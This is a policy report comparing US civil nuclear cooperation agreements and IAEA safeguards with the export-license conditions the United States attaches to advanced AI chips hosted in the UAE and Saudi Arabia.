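# Safeguards for AI computing power hosted abroad: what civil nuclear cooperation can and cannot teach

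## What does hosting frontier compute abroad involve, and what could go wrong?

Frontier compute means the large clusters of advanced AI chips that companies need to train or run the most capable AI models. The United States has more of these clusters than any other country, and its companies design most of the chips. Since 2025, American firms and their partners have also been building clusters in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and other countries that make no such chips and are not among the closest US allies. American law controls the export of the chips. Before approving an export, the US government wants assurance that the chips will stay at the declared site, that barred customers will not use them, and that everyone involved will keep to agreed limits on use. Countries that sell nuclear reactors and fuel have faced a similar problem since the 1950s and have addressed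 it with bilateral agreements, bookkeeping and inspections.

### Chips, clusters and data centers

An AI chip is a processor that performs very many calculations at the same time. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU). Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, reports in *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) that one American company, Nvidia, held about 90 percent of the market for data center GPUs. A GPU needs a host server with ordinary processors, memory and storage, so vendors often sell GPUs already built into racks of servers, as the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, explains in its *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026). Fast network links join thousands of these servers into a cluster, which can work on one problem as if it were a single machine.

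A data center is the building or campus that houses the servers, together with their power supply and cooling. According to the research group Epoch AI, the largest known data center is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Its computing hardware can draw 1,246 megawatts, compared with the roughly 800 megawatts that the city of San Diego draws on average. It has the computing power of roughly 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit.

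These machines do two kinds of work. The first is training, in which developers feed a model enormous amounts of data and adjust the numbers inside it until its output improves. A leading training run lasts weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Egan cites an estimate of 6.4 × 10²⁶ calculations and a cluster of 200,000 GPUs for training Grok 4, which the company xAI released in July 2025. Training produces a file of numbers, the model weights, which anyone with access can copy like any other file.

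Running a finished model, or inference, means loading its weights onto chips and answering users' requests. A single request takes a tiny fraction of the computation that training does, but the total can be large because a popular model has millions of users and newer models compute for longer before they answer. The same chips can be used for training or inference. A site can also run many jobs at once or be split among several users, as Epoch AI points out in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), so the size of a data center does not show how it is being used. Both training and inference require the weights to be on site, so even a data center that only answers requests holds a working copy of the model.

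### Why companies build abroad

Electricity is the most pressing reason to host compute abroad. Egan argues that permitting and regulation in the United States limit how fast large data centers can get the energy they need, while some countries with fewer constraints have power and money ready. The money matters because a single large site costs tens of billions of dollars. The first gigawatt of the planned Abu Dhabi campus is priced at $30 billion, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, points to the Gulf's cheap energy, its sovereign wealth funds and its governments' political commitment, and estimates that the region could take 5 to 10 percent of new AI GPU installations over the next decade.

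Time matters as much as cost. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, a developer who waits two years for a grid connection falls more than three doublings behind. Distance to users matters less. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) notes that nearly half of the world's people live within 3,200 kilometers of the UAE. A nearby data center can serve them with less delay, which is a reason to run models in the Gulf but has little bearing on training, where no user is waiting.

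Host governments have their own reasons for wanting frontier compute. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* presents the company's Abu Dhabi project as part of an effort to help governments build "sovereign AI capability", meaning capacity that is located in the country and serves its needs. According to the Middle East Institute's *AI, the Gulf, and the US*, Gulf states want to develop and deploy AI as well as invest in it, and they expect large-scale computing to give them bargaining power, as oil has. This aim conflicts with the supplier's, because a government that pays for national capacity will want control over it, and every condition that the United States attaches to the chips reduces that control.

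### Who the parties are

The Abu Dhabi project shows how many parties can be involved in hosting chips abroad. The United States is the supplier state, the country whose law governs the export. Nvidia is the chipmaker. The UAE is the host state, where the data center stands. It is also a third country, since it is neither the supplier nor China, the rival that the controls target. G42, an Emirati AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, is building the first cluster, Stargate UAE. Two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, are due to run the data center as its operators (SoftBank Group, *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE*, 2025). A tenant is a customer who uses the chips, often remotely from another country.

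The 2025 announcements left open who would own the chips. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* raised the possibility that G42 would own the whole cluster and American companies would rent portions of it. In that case, an American cloud company might rent most of the machines and sell computing time to its own customers, such as a bank in Mumbai and a software firm in Singapore whose parent company may be in another country. The person using a given chip would then be several contracts removed from its owner, and even further from the official in Washington who approved the export. The U.S. Department of Commerce described the campus's capacity as reserved for large American cloud companies and approved cloud providers, but cloud providers normally sell computing time to other customers.

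### Five things that could go wrong

The simplest danger is physical diversion, in which someone moves the chips to a barred country. Egan writes that smuggling has already given China illegal access to advanced chips and eroded the American lead. GPUs usually travel inside servers, so a smuggled shipment is bulky and valuable but otherwise looks like ordinary computer equipment.

A barred customer may be able to benefit from exported chips without obtaining them. Konstantin Pilz, a researcher who studies AI computing, told the news site Transformer that Gulf states could keep every chip at home and still give China cloud access, or train models themselves and send those to China. People who accept this danger disagree about what to prohibit. In *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good* (2025), Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie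 Endowment would bar Chinese customers from using exported chips to train advanced models or do military or intelligence work. They would not exclude those customers altogether, since a Chinese firm that rents foreign computing power remains dependent on it. An inspector enforcing these limits would therefore have to know what Chinese customers were doing with the chips, not just who the customers were.

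Thieves may also copy the model weights, which can run on other hardware. The original stays in place, so the owner may not notice the theft. Yusuf Mahmood of the research organization RAND told Transformer that weights would be significantly harder to secure in data centers abroad. Pilz agreed, partly because American intelligence agencies are less able to prevent or investigate a theft in another country.

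An approved tenant at an approved site can still use the chips for a forbidden purpose. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that tens of thousands of chips would be enough to model nuclear weapons or do sophisticated intelligence analysis, and a site with a million chips could do this work with a small share of them. They add that even American cloud companies can see only part of what their customers do. Putting an American company in charge therefore usefully gives the US government someone to hold responsible, but it does not reveal what the tenants are computing.

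The last danger comes from the host government itself. If it concluded that the United States had broken its side of the deal, or that AI had become too important to leave under foreign control, it could freeze payments, turn back to Chinese suppliers or try to seize the chips, as Just Security warned. It could also get much of the benefit from the threat alone. Outright seizure has a cost that grows with time, since AI chips last only three to five years before they need replacing, on Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy's figures, and the country that would have to license the replacements is the one the host has just robbed. But three years is a long time in AI, and a host that valued a single large training run highly enough might accept the price. (A hostile neighbor is a different problem: Iranian strikes damaged data centers in the UAE and Bahrain in March 2026, and no promise by the host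 could have prevented that.)

Much of the debate about exported chips concerns location verification, which means checking roughly where a chip is by technical means, such as timing its response to a server at a known location. This directly addresses smuggling. If a chip licensed for Abu Dhabi responds from Shenzhen, the supplier has proof that it was moved. If the chip stops responding, the supplier has a reason to ask questions, though the chip may simply have failed. Location verification does very little against the other dangers, because a chip stays where it is licensed to be when a barred customer uses it over the internet, someone copies model weights from it, or an approved tenant uses it to simulate warheads. Seized chips also stay in place, and the supplier would hear of the seizure from the expelled operator long before any location data changed.

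### What safeguards are, and why people compare chips with nuclear material

Nuclear safeguards are measures to check whether a state uses nuclear material and equipment only as it promised. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, carries out most of them. Plant operators keep accounts of their uranium and plutonium, inspectors compare the accounts with their own measurements, and seals and cameras cover the time between visits. Inspectors cannot physically stop a government from emptying its own plutonium store, but they can notice the loss early enough for other governments to respond. A government that expects to be found out also has less reason to try. Under the IAEA's standard agreement with states that have renounced nuclear weapons, the aim of safeguards is timely detection of diversion, and deterrence through the risk of early detection.

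People compare hosting AI chips abroad to civil nuclear cooperation because the bargain looks similar. In his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, President Eisenhower proposed sharing peaceful nuclear technology, and the resulting arrangement gave countries access in return for oversight and limits on weapons work. Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University and her co-author note that several proposals for governing AI draw on this model, and Cullen O'Keefe named his essay *Chips for Peace* (2024) after it. American law still requires a bilateral pact, called a 123 agreement, before reactors or their fuel can be exported, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (2026). Chips seem to suit similar treatment because, as Egan stresses, they are physical objects with a narrow supply chain, which makes them far easier to control than algorithms or know-how.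 But Hatz and her co-author say that AI has no obvious equivalent of weapons-grade material, so it is harder to decide which use the bargain should forbid.

Nuclear safeguards consist of many separate tools, and some may carry over to chips while others do not, so a general likeness between chips and uranium settles little. Whether a tool carries over depends on what it measures, what makes the measurement reliable, and whether the same conditions hold for chips. For example, the seal that an inspector puts on a container of spent reactor fuel shows whether anyone has opened the container since the last visit. It is reliable because it is hard to forge and because nobody has an ordinary reason to open the container for years at a time. An inspector could put the same seal on a rack of AI servers, but technicians open racks whenever a part fails, so a broken seal would often indicate only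 a routine repair.

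## How does civil nuclear cooperation bind a recipient country?

Inspectors can seal a container of spent fuel only if the country's government has already agreed to let them in. Countries that buy reactors and fuel from the United States make many of their promises in a 123 agreement, named after Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act. The agreement also sets out what the United States may do if the recipient breaks a promise.

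### The bargain behind Atoms for Peace

After the Second World War, American law kept nuclear technology secret even from close allies, but the Soviet Union and Britain still built bombs. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly, Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give uranium to an international agency, which would supply it to other countries for electricity, medicine and agriculture. Congress rewrote the Atomic Energy Act in 1954 to permit cooperation. The proposal led to the IAEA, but the agency never became the large uranium bank Eisenhower had described. Supplier countries mostly sold reactors and fuel directly to customers, and the agency checked how customers used them. By 1956 the United States had concluded agreements with Canada, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea, according to the Congressional Research Service.

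Recipients accepted these checks because the technology would have taken them many years to develop. The United States hoped that countries able to buy fuel would see no need to build plants to make it, because such plants can also make bomb material. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from 0.7 percent in natural uranium to between 3 and 5 percent for most power reactors. The same machines can enrich uranium to 90 percent, which is weapons grade. Reaching 20 percent takes most of the work needed to reach 90 percent, as the Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington group that advocates tighter limits on weapons, notes in its analysis of the Saudi agreement. Reprocessing separates plutonium from used fuel, and plutonium can also be used in a bomb.

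After India tested a nuclear explosive in 1974, Congress passed the Nuclear Nonproliferation Act of 1978, which made the terms of nuclear cooperation agreements much stricter. The United States now has 26 such agreements in force, covering 50 countries, Taiwan and the IAEA, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *123 Agreements for Peaceful Cooperation*.

### The nine conditions

Section 123 sets nine conditions for an agreement with a country that does not have nuclear weapons. In plain words, they are:

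1. Safeguards stay on everything the United States supplies, even after the agreement ends.
2. The recipient accepts IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities, including those that involve no American goods.
3. The recipient does not use supplied items for nuclear explosives or any other military purpose.
4. The United States may demand the return of supplied items, and of bomb-usable material made with them, if the recipient explodes a nuclear device or abandons its IAEA safeguards agreement.
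5. The recipient gets American consent before it passes supplied material or secret data to anyone else.
6. The recipient physically protects the material against theft and sabotage.
7. The recipient gets American approval before it enriches or reprocesses supplied material, or material made with supplied items.
8. The recipient gets American approval in advance for the places where it stores plutonium and highly enriched uranium.
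9. If the United States transfers sensitive technology, such as the design of an enrichment plant, all these conditions also apply to whatever the recipient builds or produces with it.

Eight of the nine conditions apply only to what the United States supplied and what the recipient made with it. The second condition goes further and requires safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use, whoever supplied it.

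The conditions have to cover what a reactor produces as well as what the United States supplies, because a reactor changes its fuel. Some of the uranium turns into plutonium, so after a few years the most dangerous material on the site is material the United States never shipped. American rights extend to all the plutonium made in an American reactor, but only to a share of it if just some of the fuel is American. The UAE's 123 agreement, printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States* (2009), sets that share equal to the proportion of American material in the total used to make the plutonium. If one-quarter of the uranium used in a foreign-built reactor were American, the United States would have rights over one-quarter of the plutonium. The same calculation applies again if the operator turns that plutonium into new fuel.

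Consent to reprocessing shows how much discretion the conditions leave to the supplier. Before a partner can reprocess American-origin fuel in a newer plant, the Secretaries of State and Energy must judge that this will not significantly increase the risk of proliferation. By law, they must give most weight to timely warning, meaning whether the United States would learn of a diversion well before the country could turn the material into a bomb. Washington can also give its consent far in advance. After 1978, Japan had to ask repeatedly for permission to send used fuel to Europe for reprocessing. Its revised agreement of 1988 gave it consent for 30 years, as the Congressional Research Service recounts. The agreement still required consent, but Washington no longer decided on each transfer.

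The right of return is hard to use. Under the UAE agreement, the United States may stop cooperation, demand its goods back and end the agreement on 90 days' notice if the UAE seriously violates the main conditions. It must then pay fair market value for what it removes, and it must consider whether the violation was deliberate and, if it was not, try to give the UAE a chance to correct it. A country could return fresh fuel or spare parts, but it could not easily return a power reactor that has been running for ten years. In practice, a recipient has more reason to fear losing future fuel and parts than having to return what it already has.

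The main conditions on a recipient country continue after the agreement expires. The UAE agreement runs for 30 years, but its main conditions apply for as long as any supplied item remains in the country or under its control, unless both governments agree that the item no longer has any relevant nuclear use. The supplier commits to less. The United States promises only to "endeavor" to ensure a reliable fuel supply, and a 123 agreement does not oblige it to sell anything. Each export still needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the independent agency that regulates civil nuclear power.

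### How the agreements depend on the IAEA

The United States relies on the IAEA to check these promises and does not routinely send its own inspectors. Each partner has a separate safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The US agreement with the UAE, for example, requires IAEA safeguards on all nuclear activities in the country and a national system of accounts for nuclear material. It also gives the United States the right to ask for the current inventory of material under the agreement, and requires the UAE to authorize the IAEA to share information about how safeguards are working.

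If the IAEA stopped applying safeguards in the UAE for any reason, the two governments would have to arrange an equivalent system at once. Under the agreement's text, as printed by the U.S. House of Representatives, the United States could then review the design of facilities, require records, install measuring devices and send inspectors wherever it needs to account for the material. Each inspector would need the UAE's approval, which the UAE could not unreasonably withhold. A 123 agreement therefore costs the supplier little, because an international inspectorate already exists, but it still gives the supplier a right to inspect if that inspectorate stops.

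An ordinary safeguards agreement mainly lets inspectors check what a government has declared. The Additional Protocol gives them more information and wider access, so they have a better chance of finding a secret plant. The Atomic Energy Act does not require a partner to have an Additional Protocol, but 146 were in force worldwide by September 2026, and among the countries with 123 agreements only Argentina and Brazil lacked one, according to the Congressional Research Service. Those two countries inspect each other's nuclear material through a joint system, alongside the IAEA.

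### What Congress can stop

The president negotiates a 123 agreement and sends it to Congress with an assessment of its proliferation risks. Congress has 90 days of "continuous session" to review it: 30 for consultation with the foreign affairs committees and 60 for consideration by both chambers. Weekends count, but long adjournments do not. If a Congress ends before the review is complete, the count starts again in the next one.

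An agreement that meets all nine conditions can take effect after the review unless Congress passes a joint resolution against it. The president can veto that resolution, so in practice opponents need two-thirds of both chambers. If the president has exempted the agreement from any condition, it can take effect only if Congress passes a law approving it. This gives presidents a strong reason to stay within the nine conditions, and none of the agreements now in force counts as exempt.

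Since 2019, Congress has required an extra step before an agreement with a country that lacks an Additional Protocol. The president must send Congress a report on why the agreement would serve American security, then wait at least 90 days before submitting the risk assessment for that country. This delays the agreement and makes the administration justify it, but does not give Congress a new veto.

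Congress can also block trade after it has let an agreement through. It approved the first agreement with China in 1985 but barred export licenses until the president certified that China would use the goods peacefully. After the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, it added sanctions. President Clinton made the certifications in January 1998, and the agreement could operate from that March, more than twelve years after Congress approved it.

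### The UAE gave up more than the law required

The UAE announced in 2008 that it would buy its nuclear fuel abroad instead of making it, and its 123 agreement made this policy a legal duty. Under Article 7, the UAE may not have enrichment or reprocessing facilities on its territory, whoever supplies the equipment or material. An ordinary agreement would only have required American consent to enrich American uranium or use American equipment, so the UAE could have bought uranium and centrifuges elsewhere and enriched without consent.

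The agreement also required the UAE to bring an Additional Protocol into force before the United States licensed any exports. President Obama sent the agreement to Congress on May 21, 2009, and it entered into force on December 17, two months after the congressional review ended, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program and Proposed U.S. Nuclear Cooperation*. The protocol entered into force a year later. A State Department spokesman called the agreement "the gold standard" in 2010, and people now use that phrase for the combination of no enrichment, no reprocessing and an Additional Protocol.

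The UAE now gets about a quarter of its electricity from four Korean-designed reactors at Barakah, according to the Washington Institute's *Setting Up the Next Phase of U.S.-UAE Nuclear Cooperation*. But few countries followed its example. The Obama administration decided in 2013 not to demand the same renunciation from every partner, and the 2014 agreement with Vietnam included only a political statement that Vietnam intended to buy fuel on the world market. Jane Darby Menton (2026), in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, counts only the UAE and Taiwan as meeting the full standard.

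### India kept its weapons program outside

India could not meet the second condition. It had nuclear weapons, had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and would not let the IAEA inspect its weapons facilities. In 2006 Congress passed the Hyde Act, which allowed the president to waive this condition and some others, and in 2008 it passed another law approving the finished agreement. India promised to use American goods peacefully while it continued to make bomb material elsewhere. Inspectors could check that promise at the sites under safeguards, but they could not show that India's nuclear program as a whole was peaceful.

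The United States kept some control over what India could do with American fuel. The agreement gave India consent to reprocess it, but only in a new national plant under IAEA safeguards. A 2010 arrangement set procedures for two such plants and allowed American officials to visit them to review physical security. To use any additional plant, India needs another arrangement, which must go to Congress.

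Supporters of the Indian agreement expected it to lead to reactor sales, but according to the Arms Control Association, no American company has sold India a reactor since the agreement took effect. A supplier that relaxes a condition to win business makes that concession immediately, even though the business may never come.

### The Saudi agreement leaves enrichment open

Talks between the United States and Saudi Arabia lasted more than a decade, largely because the Saudis would not renounce enrichment and reprocessing or accept an Additional Protocol. The Trump administration dropped both demands. The two energy ministers completed the signing on July 22, 2026, and the president sent the agreement to Congress on August 24. The administration at first kept the whole document classified. *Trump has submitted civil nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia to Congress* (Lee, Kim and Madhani, 2026)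 describes this as unusual. The administration has since released the main text, but two side letters remain secret, according to FDD's *Saudi Nuclear Deal Raises Concern Over Diluted U.S. Nonproliferation Standards* (2026).

Under the text, the two governments would first conduct a two-year joint study and could then agree in writing to allow enrichment in Saudi Arabia, but they would not have to. A plant using American technology could enrich uranium to 5 percent, and the limit could rise to 20 percent after a second study. The United States has never transferred enrichment technology to a country without nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association cites press reports of a "black box" plant that Americans would build and run without giving Saudi staff access to the centrifuges. The Wall Street Journal has also reported that if the study went against an American-built plant, Saudi Arabia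 could start its own program or turn to another supplier after ten years. The secret letters may contain these terms, so nobody outside the two governments and Congress can fully judge how much the public text restrains Saudi Arabia.

A bilateral safeguards agreement, which the IAEA would carry out, takes the place of the Additional Protocol. It adds reporting duties and short-notice inspections, but only at "covered sites" where the two countries cooperate. The IAEA's board must approve it before any cooperation begins. Saudi Arabia remains under the ordinary safeguards that the NPT requires, so the cooperation agreement meets the second condition and needed no exemption.

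#### The administration's case

Energy Secretary Chris Wright said in the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) that the two agreements "uphold the highest standards of nuclear safety and nonproliferation". The administration also expects them to bring American companies billions of dollars in business. In an earlier report to Congress, quoted in PBS's *Proposed Saudi-U.S. deal could allow uranium enrichment, arms control experts warn*, it argued that years of American inaction had helped competitors. Russia and China sell reactors on easier terms, so if Washington stays out, it may have no influence over the Saudi program. Wright has also played down the prospect of enrichment, noting that Saudi Arabia does not yet have a power reactor that would need the fuel.

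Supporters are right that the gold standard is a poor test of what is normal, since 24 of the 26 existing agreements do not meet it. But this argument holds only for enrichment, not for the Additional Protocol, because all but two American partners have accepted a protocol. Wright suggested that only two had, but Menton points out that he reversed the figures.

#### The objections

The Arms Control Association objects most strongly to the limit on where inspectors can go. The bilateral agreement would help inspectors notice if someone removed material from a site where Americans were working. It apparently would not let them demand access to a suspected secret site, which is the main purpose of the Additional Protocol. Centrifuges fit into small or underground buildings, so a government that wanted a bomb would have reason to put them where Americans had never worked. Saudi Crown Prince Mohammed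 bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran developed a bomb, "we will follow suit as soon as possible". There is no evidence that Saudi Arabia has broken its NPT obligations, but the statement makes the lack of access more serious than it would be in, say, Norway.

Menton accepts that the strength of the special terms depends on how large the American role becomes. The administration could argue that covered sites will make up most of the Saudi program if American companies supply most of it. But the public text allows any company that both governments approve to be a "qualified supplier", and it does not show how long the Saudis must favor American firms. Even if American companies supplied every declared plant, that would not help inspectors search for an undeclared one.

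The Association also expects the agreement to weaken rules that other suppliers follow. Since 2011, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, 48 states that coordinate their export rules, has advised its members to sell enrichment technology only to countries with an Additional Protocol. The guidelines are not binding, and they allow "appropriate safeguards agreements" with the IAEA as an interim measure, so Washington has some basis for arguing that its arrangement complies. Washington's unclassified risk assessment does not include this argument. Russia and China have so far shown little interest in selling enrichment technology to their customers, which weakens the claim that the Saudis would otherwise get it from them. But an American exception would make it harder to object if they began to sell it.

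#### Where the agreement stands in December 2026

The U.S.-Saudi agreement was not yet in force at the start of December. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), an analysis from a research institute on the Gulf states, reported on December 3 that the agreement was likely to take effect later that month. If the current Congress ended before the review period did, the president would have to submit the agreement again (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). The next Congress may be less receptive, since Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November.

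The day after announcing the agreement, Trump made it conditional on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states have established relations with Israel. The agreement's text contains no such condition. The White House has repeated the demand without explaining how it would keep the agreement from taking effect after the review, according to a CNN report carried by KQ2. The UAE agreement took effect only when the two governments exchanged diplomatic notes after the review, so the president could probably delay the Saudi agreement by withholding a similar note. Even with the agreement in force, no reactor or fuel could leave the United States without an export license. The new Congress could try to attach conditions to those licenses, as an earlier one did with China, but the president could veto them.

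### The UAE can ask for what its neighbors get

The Saudi agreement could also loosen the Emirati one. When Obama sent the UAE agreement to Congress, he explained that it contained an equal-terms clause, which the negotiators modeled on a 1981 agreement with Egypt. The clause confirms that the UAE's terms will be no less favorable than those in any civil nuclear agreement the United States makes with another Middle Eastern country that has no nuclear weapons. If the Saudi agreement takes effect, the UAE will be able to point out that its neighbor did not have to renounce enrichment.

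This does not automatically release the UAE from Article 7. Under another article, either side can request a review at any time, but the terms can change only if both governments agree. The UAE would therefore have a strong claim to new terms but would still need Washington's consent. The UAE may not want an enrichment plant anyway, since most countries find it cheaper to buy enriched uranium than to make it, as Menton notes. Even then, the right to ask would be useful, because the UAE could give up its claim in exchange for another concession.

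Long before anyone could invoke it, the clause made renunciation easier for the UAE to accept in 2009, because a neighbor that held out for better terms would not leave it permanently worse off. It also gave American negotiators a reason to resist Saudi demands, since any concession to Riyadh might have to go to Abu Dhabi as well. Once Washington makes the concession anyway, the clause helps spread it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Saudi Nuclear Deal Would Set a Dangerous New Proliferation Precedent* asks whether the Emiratis will seek a similar relaxation, and what the next customer will want. The clause has no legal force outside the Middle East, so South Korea's current negotiations with Washington over its own uranium enrichment program give the UAE no claim.

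## What conditions does the United States attach to AI chips abroad today?

The United States controls AI chips mainly through export licenses, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues to companies. It has no equivalent of a 123 agreement for chips. BIS has changed its policy several times since 2024. As of December 2026, exporters need no license to send chips to approved buyers in the UAE, but they still need one to send the same chips to Qatar or Saudi Arabia. A new rule also requires a license for chips almost anywhere abroad if a Chinese company is going to rent enough of them.

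### How an export license works

An export license permits a company to send particular goods to a particular buyer for a stated use. The exporter, often a chipmaker or server vendor, tells BIS what it wants to ship, who will receive the goods and how the buyer will use them. BIS consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, then approves the application, with or without conditions, or refuses it. For a data center, the conditions might bar certain customers, set standards for guarding the servers or require regular reports on where the chips are. The exporter must tell the buyer which conditions apply to the buyer, and a company that ignores them breaks American law.

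Whether an exporter needs a license depends on the chip and the destination. BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), the trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. BIS also sorts countries into groups. Group A:5 consists mostly of close allies such as Britain and Japan, and D:5 contains the countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea. Exporters need a license to send advanced AI chips to Saudi Arabia and Qatar, which are in D:4, a group for countries that raise concerns about missile technology.

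Each license requirement comes with a review policy, which can matter more than the requirement itself. Under a "presumption of denial", the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refuses almost every application. Under case-by-case review, it weighs each application and may approve it with conditions. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China itself from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Exporters still needed a license, but they now had a realistic chance of getting one.

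Unlike a 123 agreement, a license binds companies rather than the host government, which promises nothing unless American officials separately ask it to. Congress does not vote on individual licenses. Their terms are usually secret because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 protects licensing information from disclosure unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that releasing it is in the national interest.

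### Approved data centers and national caps

In the fall of 2024, BIS extended its older "validated end user" program to foreign data centers. Under the program, BIS vets a company once and then lets it receive controlled goods without a separate license for each shipment, provided that it meets continuing obligations. Data centers accepted closer scrutiny in return for faster deliveries. BIS reviewed their ownership, customers and security before approving them, could send officials to the site, and required regular reports afterwards.

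The Biden administration built this program into a much larger scheme in its last days. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, divided the world into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies faced few restrictions, and countries under an arms embargo could not buy advanced chips. Most countries, including the UAE, fell in between. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* gives the limits for this middle tier:

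- A buyer could import up to about 1,700 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, without a license. These did not count toward the national limit.
- Companies without validated status shared a national cap of 50,000 chips.
- The cap rose to 100,000 if the country's government signed an agreement with the United States.
- A company with "national" validated status could obtain up to 320,000 H100s if it met strict security requirements.

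Companies from the United States and certain allied countries could apply for "universal" status, which let them build data centers in most of the world under a single authorization, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. This favored large American cloud companies, and Alper and Nellis of Reuters describe the rule as an attempt to route most purchases through a handful of them and keep much of the construction in the United States.

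The larger cap for governments that signed an agreement resembled the bargain behind Atoms for Peace, since a country got more of the technology by accepting more conditions. But the extra 50,000 chips would have been a modest reward, because a single company could get more than three times the higher cap through validated status. A host that mainly wanted large data centers therefore had more reason to get its companies approved than to negotiate a treaty-like agreement. The diffusion rule also required a license for the weights of certain advanced models whose developers keep those weights private.

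No buyer was ever subject to the caps. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule and until January 2026 to meet the new security requirements for validated data centers, according to Export Compliance Daily. Chip companies and several allied governments objected, and in May 2025, just before President Trump visited the Gulf, BIS announced it would not enforce the rule. It promised a simpler replacement but published no general rule for another eighteen months.

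### The approvals for G42 and Humain

With the diffusion rule gone, the administration negotiated with individual buyers. During Trump's visit, the United States and the UAE announced a framework, the "US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership". The U.S. Department of Commerce said the Abu Dhabi campus would build on it. Older rules still required licenses for both the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

In November 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce approved chip sales to G42 and to Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, which were among Nvidia's most powerful chips. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and said that BIS would monitor compliance, but it did not specify the requirements. It added that BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding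 these requirements", so the details may not have been settled when Commerce announced the approvals.

At least one condition concerned investment rather than security. According to Tom's Hardware, licenses for Nvidia and another American chipmaker, Cerebras, required the UAE to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar it spent on its own. Under such a term, buyers in other countries would have to find twice as much capital. Tom's Hardware argues that it would double the price of their hardware, but that overstates the cost, since an investor gets a share of a data center for the money. The investment does not reveal how the chips in Abu Dhabi are being used, but it might discourage a host from breaking other promises, because the United States could freeze the host's assets on American territory.

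The approvals covered far fewer chips than the buyers wanted. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) calculates that 35,000 chips would fill one 100-megawatt data center in each country. G42 had earlier sought 100,000 chips a year, and Humain had advertised plans for 600,000 over three years. By July 2026, G42 had received only a "first batch" of unstated size. The Commerce Department reportedly held back approval until the UAE fulfilled its investment pledges, and officials elsewhere in the government worried about the UAE's relations with China and G42's reported ties to China's Huawei.

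Just Security also notes that the approvals came after the UAE's national security adviser, who controls G42, paid $500 million for a stake in a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of Trump and his envoy, Steve Witkoff. The timing does not show that the purchase influenced the decision. But because the security terms are secret, the administration cannot easily answer that suspicion by citing the terms G42 had to accept.

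### The draft rule of early 2026

On February 26, 2026, Commerce sent other agencies a draft rule titled "AI Action Plan Implementation". The draft would have required American approval for exports anywhere in the world, with conditions based mainly on the number of chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). The diffusion rule had instead set limits mainly by country.

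Under a planned rule that the Commerce Department has withdrawn, orders of up to 1,000 GB300s would have gone through a quick review, according to Tom's Hardware. Buyers of medium-sized clusters would have needed Commerce's permission before applying for a license. They would also have had to disclose their business activities and might have had to accept on-site inspections by American officials. Foreign firms seeking up to 100,000 chips would have needed government-to-government assurances, according to Reuters' *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*.

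The draft's heaviest terms began at 200,000 chips. Reuters reported that Commerce was considering requiring either security guarantees or foreign investment in American data centers at that level. Tom's Hardware reported that the draft required both, and that the threshold applied to a cluster operated by one company in one country. If that account is right, a host could have avoided the heaviest terms by dividing its chips among several companies.

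Commerce withdrew the draft on March 13, fifteen days after sending it out, and gave no reason. A former official told Reuters that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration about how to spread American AI while protecting national security (Freifeld 2026). Commerce had described the diffusion rule as "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous", but people familiar with the new draft said it seemed quite burdensome too. Even a buyer in Britain or Japan would have needed advance permission for more than 1,000 chips.

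The draft shows that officials considered making inspections and government promises a normal part of large chip sales. It was withdrawn, so Commerce continued to settle the terms deal by deal.

### The UAE joins the favored group

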